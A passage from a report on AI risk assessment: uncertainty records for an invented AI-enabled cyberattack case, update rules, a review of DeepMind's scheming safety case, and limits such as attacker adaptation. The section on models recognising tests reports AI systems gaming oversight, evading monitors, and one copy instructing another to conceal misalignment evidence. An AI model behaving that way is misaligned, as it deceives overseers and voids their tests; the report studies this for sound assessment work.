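| Number of attempts | Attempts in 2027 | 20 (10 to 30) | Both: some victims do not report, and criminals' choices vary | 3, 3, 2, 1 | Criminals use version 1 all year | Better incident reports; a price cut or new tool | Nov 20, 2026 |
| Success probability | Long-run share of attempts that succeed | 1% or 10%, equally credible | Lack of knowledge about the rate; at a given rate, each result is chance | 2, 1, 2, 0 | Attacks with earlier tools are a fair guide | A trial of attacks with version 1 | Sep 3, 2026 |
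| Effect of the AI model | Expected successes that would not happen without version 1 | 0.04 to 1 | Lack of knowledge | Not scored | The model either doubles the attempts or raises the success probability by a quarter | A trial with and without the model; police interviews with criminals | Sep 3, 2026 |
| Defenders' response | Change in the success probability during 2027 | None; the alternative is a fall from 10% to 1% after five attempts | Both | 1, 1, 1, 2 | Defenders do not adapt | Success rates by month | Sep 3, 2026 |
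| Loss | Average cost of a successful attack | Over $1 million; no upper figure | Both | Not scored | Money is an adequate measure of the harm | Insurance claims | Jun 12, 2026 |
| Missing pathways | Successful attacks in 2027 by anyone else, such as spies or employees | No estimate | Lack of knowledge | Not scored | The 53% leaves these out | A successful attack of this kind | Dec 1, 2026 |

The pedigree scores in the first two rows are for proxy, empirical basis, method and validation, in that order. Nobody measured the assumption that defenders do not adapt, so its scores use the criteria for assumptions: situational limitations, plausibility, choice space and agreement among peers. The other three rows have no scores because they do not affect the 53%. The record does not average the scores, and *Privacy Foundations* also advises against reducing the evidence for a claim to one score.

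The fourth column describes in words how the uncertainty splits between chance and lack of knowledge, but the assessors can also calculate the split for the main result. Learning the true success rate would, on average, remove 49% of the variance in whether a successful attack happens in 2027. The remaining 51% is chance, which studying the criminals will not reduce.

The assessors should also check how much each entry affects the answer. If 10 and 30 attempts are equally likely and independent of the success rate, the yearly chance falls from 53% to 49%. If 30 attempts always go with the higher rate and 10 with the lower one, it stays at 53%. The assessors could also add a third case, in which the success rate starts at 10% and falls to 1% as defenders adapt. The yearly chance in that case is 49%, and giving it a weight of 0.3 and each constant rate 0.35 makes the overall answer 52%. The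 weights on the two constant rates matter much more, because changing them can move the answer anywhere from 18% to 88%. The success rate also has weaker evidence than the other scored number, so it is the entry to work on.

The last row affects how people can use the result. The 53% is a central estimate for criminal groups, but only a lower bound for attacks by anyone. Jackson and colleagues report a concern from their workshop that many AI risk models likewise give only lower bounds because they cover so few scenarios.

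The last column gives the date someone last checked whether the evidence still supported the entry, which may be long after anyone last edited the entry. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that any change to an AI system, such as retraining or a new tool, can invalidate older evidence, so it requires evidence to have timestamps and links to earlier versions. Safeguards also need dated checks.

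### A summary that follows from the table

Benford and colleagues require a concise summary of the uncertainty for the front of an assessment. For this record, it could read:

> The assessors put the probability of at least one successful attack in 2027 at 53%. An attack is successful if a criminal group using version 1 of the model costs an organisation more than $1 million. The assessors assume that criminals make 20 attempts and use version 1 all year. On that assumption, the probability is 18% if 1% of attempts succeed and 88% if 10% do. The assessors find these two success rates equally credible, and a trial could help show which is right. The rates come from two consultants' estimates, which nobody has checked. The 53% already allows for this weakness, but it does not cover the new version due in June, because the assessors have no test results for it.

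The sentences about the new version follow EFSA's rule for an unquantified uncertainty. They give the cause and the assumption without suggesting how much the new version might matter. The full record would also include which links the uncertainty affects and how the assessors could resolve it.

A vaguer summary of the same work might read: "There is a low but uncertain risk of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks. Some limitations remain, but they are unlikely to change this conclusion."

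| Wording | Defect |
|---|---|
| "low" | It has no range, and it may be a judgement that the risk is acceptable. |
| "uncertain" | It could refer to chance, missing knowledge, the lack of a defensible probability, or weak evidence. |
| "serious" | It sets no minimum for the damage. |
| "AI-enabled" | It names no model or version, and does not say whether attacks that would have happened anyway count. |
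| No period | The chance is 53% over one year but 66% over two. |
| "Some limitations remain" | It names none of them, so nobody can check or fix them. |
| "unlikely to change this conclusion" | It gives an opinion about the size of the limitations, which belongs in the probability. |

The vague version is also almost impossible to prove wrong. Even three successful attacks in 2027 would be consistent with the word "uncertain". One year's outcome can't refute a probability of 53% either, but it would change the estimate for the following year by a known amount.

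### Tracking assumptions

A risk model rests on many assumptions, and some stop being true without anyone noticing. Participants in the 2026 workshop proposed tracking the assumptions behind every number, along with the evidence for each assumption and the analysts' confidence in it. Whoever maintains the model can then see which assumptions may no longer hold when news arrives. Jackson and colleagues list incident databases, threat intelligence reports and logs of how people use AI models as sources of such news.

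In the cyberattack record, one entry might be "Defenders do not adapt during the year". The evidence for it is thin, the assessors have low confidence in it, and the indicator to monitor is the monthly success rate. The entry should also name who will monitor that rate. Jackson and colleagues point out that tracking depends on who can see the information and who has the authority and resources to act on it. For example, only the developer can see its own usage logs, so an outside assessor may learn very late that the number of attempts has doubled.

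Confidence ratings on assumptions could conflict with EFSA's rule, because a "low confidence" rating for an uncertainty left out of the probability would suggest something about its importance. The simplest solution is to rate only assumptions whose possible failure the assessors accounted for in the probability, such as the one about defenders' adaptation. For the version due in June, the record should give only the assumption and the event that would end it.

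The workshop did not agree on how often to update a model. Participants generally thought that updates should follow important changes in the evidence and not just fixed dates. Their examples of such changes were:

- the release of a much more capable AI model
- a report of a new kind of attack campaign
- the results of a new capability test
- the failure of a core assumption

Reviewing a threat model only on fixed dates can leave it outdated when things change quickly and waste effort when nothing has changed.

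The EU's Code of Practice, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, combines the two approaches. Developers must update their reports if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk has been seriously weakened, for example by an incident or near miss involving a similar model. Before releasing a change that calls for an update, they must finish the update. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date, and a description of what changed and why.

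One exception to the six-month update is questionable. Developers can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, but in the cyberattack example, criminals and defenders could change a great deal while the model stayed the same. The code's other triggers cover changes in how people use a model, but only after the developer becomes aware of them. The best reason to keep a regular date is that someone then has to look for events nobody has noticed.

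### An update after a trial

Suppose a security company publishes the results of a trial two weeks after the assessors finish the record. Its staff used version 1 to attack 30 organisations that had agreed to take part, and every attack failed.

The assessors should first compare this result with what their record predicted. Jackson and colleagues suggest making this comparison with uplift trials, as a partial test of a risk model, before adding the trial data to the model. If the trial accurately represented real attacks, the record implied a 39% chance of 30 straight failures, so the result is unsurprising. If ten attacks had succeeded, the assessors should have replaced both rates. Even at the higher rate, 10%, the chance of ten or more successes is less than one in 2,000, and shifting weight between the two rates could never raise the estimate above 10%.

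At face value, 30 failures reduce the credence in the 10% case from 50% to about 5%. But organisations that volunteer for such a trial may be unusually well defended. Say the assessors think there is a 16% chance that the trial was so hard that every attack would have failed at either rate. The credence then falls only to 20%, and the yearly chance of at least one successful attack becomes

0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 88% ≈ 32%

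The 18% and 88% stay the same because the trial changes only the weights on them. The expected number of successes falls from 1.1 to 0.56. In the success probability row, the pedigree profile might rise from 2, 1, 2, 0 to 3, 3, 2, 0, because the assessors now have a small sample of attacks with version 1 itself. That row gets a new date, and the other rows keep theirs unless someone has checked them too.

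This update can change the decision on whether to buy the safeguard that costs 3 units a year, which is worth buying only if the credence in the 10% case is above about 22%. The credence was 50% before the update, which clearly justified the purchase, and is now 20%, which narrowly does not. If the assessors had put the chance that the trial was too hard at 25% instead of 16%, the credence would be 26% and the safeguard would still be worth buying. The decision now depends on how well defended the volunteers were, so that assumption needs its own entry.

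The assessors should keep the old version of the record, with a note such as "Version 1.1: yearly chance changed from 53% to 32% after a trial of 30 attacks." Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook separates the assessors' working log from a final, timestamped copy that does not change. A reviewer who has every dated copy can see what the assessors believed when someone relied on their figure.

### Failures a reviewer can find in the text

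Reviewers can find many problems without access to a developer's data. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people examined a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had used the safety case to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The review took about four person-months, with little contact with the company. Several problems were visible in the published argument, and Barrett and colleagues note that in a closer exchange they could have sent the safety case back early on.

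The following checklist draws on their findings and on the rules described in earlier sections.

- **Undefined event.** DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.
- **Unclear system or setting.** It was not clear whether "the AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
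- **No stated decision.** The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it as research.
- **No expiry condition.** The text should state what would make the conclusion invalid. This matters especially when the developer is trying to improve the very abilities whose absence makes the model safe.
- **Likelihood words without numbers,** or a number with no period.
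- **A range with no explanation.** Readers need to know whether it describes chance, ignorance or both.
- **Doubts with no stated effect.** DeepMind listed reasons its argument might fail, but did not estimate their size or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.
- **No statement of confidence.** At a minimum, the authors should identify the weakest part of their argument.
- **Evidence for a narrower claim.** The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to claims about performance on those tests, but only weak support to claims about real use.
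- **A conclusion firmer than the analysis.** Benford and colleagues tell assessors to compare the two and revise them if they do not match.
- **Averaged pedigree scores, or entries with no date.**

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's document by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They also praised the document as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points. Developers who publish less give reviewers less to criticise, so a long list of faults does not mean one developer's document is worse than its competitors' documents.

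A record can also pass every item and still be wrong. No reader could have learned from Anthropic's February report alone that the company's bioweapon filters were off for contractors.

### What to drop when time is short

The full table may be too much work in the week before a release. Assessors can drop the pedigree scores first, because a note such as "two consultants' estimates, unchecked" gives readers most of what they need. They can then replace the separate estimates for each link with a single overall judgement, like the one EFSA allows in urgent assessments.

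The record can omit the split between chance and lack of knowledge if the decision concerns a single year and nobody can wait for more evidence, because the assessors' probability for that year already combines the two. It should keep the split if the decision is hard to reverse, such as publishing a model that anyone can download.

Even a short version of the record should include the event, the overall probability, the main assumption, the evidence that would change the answer, and the date. For example, it could read: "The probability of at least one successful attack in 2027 is 30–80%, assuming that criminals use version 1 all year. This estimate should be revised when the new version is released or trial results are reported. It was last checked on December 1, 2026." The range is wide because the estimate was made quickly.

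A short record should also be labelled as short. Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook gives each assessment a code showing the level of analysis the assessors chose, the version of the method they used, and whether they worked alone or as a team. Without a label, readers may assume that the assessors examined a missing item and found nothing to report.

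## Where the methods stop working for AI

In most of the fields that developed these methods, assessors can rely on the thing they are assessing to behave the same whether or not they assess it, but assessors of AI risk often cannot. A pump's failure rate does not change when an engineer estimates it, and salmonella grows the same way whether or not anyone is testing for it. Assessors of AI risk also have fewer past events to learn from, and much of the evidence belongs to the companies whose products they are assessing.

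### Attackers choose

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. Its analysts built an event tree, a branching diagram of what could happen between a terrorist group's decision to attack and the casualties. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including those where the terrorists choose a target or a pathogen.

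In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Research Council committee criticized DHS for modelling terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events, much as reactor analysts model equipment failures. Terrorists watch what defenders do and adapt. In a draft, the committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

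*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the committee's objection with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as weapons. Multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example slightly misrepresents event trees, because analysts add up the branches, and a thousand unlikely combinations can add up to a likely attack. The more serious problem is that the tree spreads probability over options that an attacker would reject.

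Suppose terrorists could attack any of ten targets, and an attack would kill 3,000 people at one of them and 100 at each of the others (invented figures). If analysts assign every target the same probability, they will expect an average of 390 deaths per attack. But a group that knows the figures and wants to kill as many people as possible will always choose the target where 3,000 would die.

DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when giving their probabilities. It also argued that the committee's alternatives, in which analysts work out the attacker's most damaging option, assume that terrorists have too much foresight. Even the US government cannot always predict the effects of a biological attack. Terrorists choose by the damage they expect, which may be quite different from the damage they would cause. If the group in the example cannot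 tell the ten targets apart, the average is again 390.

*Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) gave a fuller defence. It accepted that terrorists adapt and discussed game theory as an additional tool, but held that a probability for a terrorist's decision depends on the analyst's knowledge, just as a probability for an earthquake does. Kaplan and Garrick would agree, and this limited point is correct, since an analyst can be 30% sure that a group will choose anthrax.

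Problems arise when defenders act on that 30%. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine one attacker who avoids whatever the defenders rank as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker chooses the top-ranked option because the defenders ranked it first, which makes the ranking right however poor their reasons for it were.

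Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker will strike one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B, and a success kills a million people. The defenders can protect one port well, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or partly protect both, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. An attacker with no further information picks B. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting both saves 480,000.

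But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, there is a 40% chance that they learn it would not and turn to A instead. Protecting B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting both now saves 576,000. The defenders had the success probabilities right but wrongly assumed that the attacker would know no more than they did.

In the same example, the attacker's research raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, although neither attack has become easier. An AI model that only helped criminals choose between targets could therefore increase the damage without improving any technique, and this kind of uplift is easy to miss.

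Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations his own article identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), they replied that he had not addressed their examples.

The record for the invented cyberattacks has this weakness too, because it treats criminals' choices partly as chance. Suppose criminals make 20 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, and half of all organisations then buy the safeguard that halves an attack's chance of success. If criminals pick targets at random, expected successes fall from 2 to 1.5 a year. If they can see who has the safeguard, they can direct all 20 attempts at organisations without it, and expected successes stay at 2.

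Assessors can still record who makes each decision in a threat model, what that person can observe, and what they think that person wants. They can then give estimates conditional on a particular choice, such as the chance of success if a group targets unprotected hospitals. When assessors can't tell what an attacker will know, Brown and Cox recommend keeping a set of possible probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that set, which follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

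### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can also react to being assessed. Developers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of it in Claude Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always put this awareness into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 put it into words much more often than earlier models did.

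OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two behaviours. In "metagaming", a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. In "oversight gaming", it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. OpenAI measures both only where they appear in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Extra tests provide less evidence about a model's behaviour if the model can recognise them. This matters because assessors normally label their ignorance about that behaviour epistemic and order more tests. Suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises no tests, it has about a one in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 of them, so a clean record is excellent evidence against bad alignment. If it recognises 99% of them,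 it could misbehave in only ten of the 1,000, and it has a 90% chance of a clean record. If it recognises all of them, it will always pass, so a clean record is no evidence against bad alignment, however many tests assessors run.

Better results can be a reason for concern. In a June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which a model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks conventional pre-release testing cannot settle the matter, because that would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

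Astra, which OpenAI released ten weeks later, illustrates the difficulty. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

A hypothetical fall from 80 flags to 40 has at least two explanations. Incidents may have fallen from 100 to 50 while the monitors kept catching 80% of them, or incidents may have stayed at 100 while the monitors' catch rate fell from 80% to 40%.

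OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned, and its evidence includes more than the count of flags. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after training the model, and the evasion appeared mostly when researchers asked for it. But six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The best hope is evidence that does not depend on how a model chooses to behave. Anthropic's researchers examined activity inside Mythos 5 and found signs that the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive while taking them. Similar work might reveal that a model is aware of a test even if it never mentions it. Touzet and colleagues are less hopeful. They consider the results of such research limited so far, and expect developers' ignorance about their models to last as long as current development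 methods do.

Assessors should estimate what share of the tests the model recognised and describe how they measured it. If they label an uncertainty "lack of knowledge", they should also name the kind of evidence that would reduce it. More runs would not reduce it if the model recognises most tests.

### Missing pathways and flawed arguments

A total over listed scenarios leaves out the harm from every scenario that is not on the list. That harm cannot be negative, so the true total is at least as large as the listed one:

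*R* = *R*(listed) + *R*(unlisted) ≥ *R*(listed)

This makes the listed total a lower bound, provided that the assessors have not overestimated the listed scenarios or counted the same attack twice. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody has an objective test for whether a list contains enough scenarios. Even the well-developed catalogues of attacks in cybersecurity are incomplete.

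Some gaps in risk assessments are avoidable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

An assessment can also go wrong when the list is complete, because the argument behind an estimate may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report concluding "one in a billion" has given the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability a decision-maker needs is

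P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

An earlier example had a calculated risk of one in a million and a 1% chance of a mistake. If the risk after a mistake is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the formula gives

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise calculation of the original one in a million would hardly help.

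A 1% chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. AI developers make such mistakes too. For example, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a health test after finding that it had configured the test wrongly.

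Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw by dividing an argument into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. For an AI system, the theory might be that behaviour in tests resembles behaviour in use, and the model might be a five-step route to an attack. If assessors are 95% sure of the theory, 90% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the calculations, the argument has about an 85% chance of being sound. With a 15% chance of a flaw, the risk in the example rises to about 154 in a million.

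A mistake can make most estimates too high as easily as too low, but an estimate of one in a million can be too low by much more than it can be too high. For the same reason, the correction matters little for moderate probabilities. A 1% chance that the argument about the cyberattacks is worthless would leave the 53% estimate between 52.5% and 53.5%.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the correction never ends. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. Suppose two arguments each put the risk at one in a million and each has a 1% chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the estimated risk falls from 11 in a million with one argument to about 1.1 in a million with both. If half of each argument's chance of a flaw comes from an assumption they share, it falls only to about 6 in a million. Anthropic's four arguments against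 severe hidden misalignment share an assumption of this kind.

The risk if the argument fails is the hardest term to support. With a 1% chance of a flaw, changing this risk from one in 1,000 to one in ten raises the overall risk from 11 to about 1,000 in a million. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are unlikely to be available, but think that rough ones are enough to change how people view a very low estimate. Assessors who report such an estimate should therefore give the calculated figure, the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, so that readers can replace any of the three.

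### No outcomes to check, and little time

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues observe that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened, and that near misses are poorly documented. An untested risk model may be wrong, but waiting for a catastrophe to test it would defeat its purpose.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose assessors think it equally likely that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1% or 10%. After four years without one, they should be 59% sure of the lower figure. This calculation assumes that the risk stayed the same while developers released much stronger models. Telling much lower probabilities apart this way would take too long to be practical. Assessors who start at even odds between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 a year would need more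 than 3,000 years without a catastrophe to become 95% sure of the lower figure.

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants suggested checking a model's internal behaviour instead. If the result barely moves when an input changes a lot, an error in that input may not matter. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least coherent. Neither check can show that the model is accurate. Jackson and colleagues reply that a risk model only has to support reasonable decisions. That is fair, but a consistently biased model could pass both checks and still lead to bad decisions.

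Risk models also go out of date quickly. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol is dated June 26, 2026. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An estimate of attackers' success rates based on Sol would have been out of date ten weeks later. OpenAI added six entries to the change log of Astra's system card before the end of September.

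Reviewers of bioterrorism risk assessments had more time than reviewers of AI models do, and still fell behind. DHS had to produce an assessment every two years, and by the time the National Research Council published its review of the 2006 edition, DHS had nearly finished or already issued the next one. Parnell and colleagues judged that the new edition did not change their conclusions, but reviewers of AI models cannot count on their conclusions still holding for the next version.

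Analysts could build change into a risk model, for example by letting defenders respond over time, but this adds more parameters to estimate. They could instead keep the model simple and revise it often, though workshop participants doubted that such a poorly funded field could keep up.

Assessors should accompany each estimate with some predictions they can test within months. In the cyberattack example, they cannot check their estimate for an attack that closes every hospital in a country, but they can predict how many attempts police will record by June and then compare the prediction with the count.

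### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A reader needs to know how a number was produced to score its pedigree. For many AI risks, developers withhold that information, sometimes for good reason. A detailed account of the hardest steps in making a weapon would help people who want to make one, and Brown and Cox show that attackers can exploit even a ranking.

The bioterrorism review shows how much access can matter. DHS had originally classified its 2006 report as secret. In its 2007 interim report, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete", but in its final report it rejected the whole framework. The committee explained that it had received the full 2006 report only after issuing the interim one. DHS disputed this, citing security records of copies sent to two members in October 2006. If the committee's account is right, the same reviewers reached very different verdicts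 on the same work before and after reading the full report. Outsiders who know an AI developer's tests only from a summary are in the same position as the committee before it read the full report.

Participants in the AI workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the scenarios and parameters. They also thought a risk model's structure is often less sensitive than its exact numbers and more useful to others. Jackson and colleagues mention NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent for a neutral body that collects information companies hesitate to give their regulators.

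Pedigree scores would suit such an arrangement. A reviewer with access could publish the profile 3, 1, 2, 0 and a one-sentence explanation without revealing how to build a weapon. Outsiders without access should leave the scores blank and write "evidence withheld". A 0 would be misleading because it means the evidence is poor, and they don't know whether it is.

### Assessors with a stake in the result

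Few people who know enough to assess a risk are entirely neutral about it. DHS noted that Parnell, who chaired the committee, had been promoting one of the recommended models at national conferences, but DHS was defending its own product. The 2010 defence had Bennett, who had managed the assessment, as a co-author, along with Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled experts with Ezell for the DHS rebuttal. Readers should know about these connections, though they don't show that anyone was wrong or insincere.

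AI developers have a larger stake in the result. Jackson and colleagues expect commercial and geopolitical interests to push developers towards low estimates, and warn that an international assessment body would face the same pressure. Separating kinds of uncertainty does not remove this pressure, and it gives assessors more ways to lower an estimate.

| Label | How it can soften a result | What a reader should ask for |
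|---|---|---|
| Chance | It suggests that nobody could have learned more. | The reason no study would help |
| Lack of knowledge | It suggests that the answer is on its way. | A named study, a date, and the precautions until then |
| Deep uncertainty | It avoids a number that could turn out wrong. | The values the assessors can rule out |
| Low confidence | It makes an alarming estimate easy to dismiss. | The ratings given to reassuring estimates with similar evidence |
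| Unquantified uncertainty | It removes a serious problem from the main probability. | The assumption, in the same sentence as the probability |
| Completeness uncertainty | It excuses an omission as unforeseeable. | A dated list of the pathways considered |

An assessor can bias a plain number as easily as a label, and the number is harder to challenge. Choosing 5% instead of 10% leaves no trace, whereas labeling a problem "chance" makes a claim that critics can dispute. Developers also publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI reported in the opening section of Astra's system card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. This is a reason not to assume the worst about every label, although readers still cannot tell what a developer left out.

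Workshop participants suggested that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit that developer, and that someone other than the developer could assign evaluators at random. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith before they have fixed it, because without it the safest advice their lawyers can give is to say nothing.

### What money or better rules could fix

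Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing AI risk by cause: a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of agreed practices. This is useful because each cause calls for a different response. A simpler test for the failures above is to ask which would remain if assessors had unlimited money and no stake in the result.

| Failure | What would remain | What money or rules could improve |
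|---|---|---|
| Attackers choose | Attackers can react to any estimate they see or guess. | Analysts could model several attackers with different aims and information. |
| Models recognise tests | Good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence. | Outside evaluators could get deeper access, and researchers could study models' internal activity. |
| Pathways are missing or arguments flawed | Nobody can prove a list complete, and no argument can fully allow for its own flaws. | Developers could list misuse scenarios systematically and commission independent second arguments. |
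| There are no outcomes to check | Unprecedented events have no record. | Assessors could test single steps and update more often. |
| Evidence is withheld | Some details are dangerous to publish. | Reviewers with access could publish scores and reasons. |
| Assessors have a stake | Experts will still have theories to defend. | Different people could assess, audit and decide. |

The second row is the least settled. If researchers learn to detect test awareness reliably from a model's internal activity, most of the problem will be one of cost and access. Otherwise, behavioural tests will keep becoming less informative as models get better at recognising them.

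A developer may be tempted to treat a failure it could fix as one that nobody could fix. The impossibility of listing every pathway to harm does not explain why a company has not listed the ones it could find in a week.
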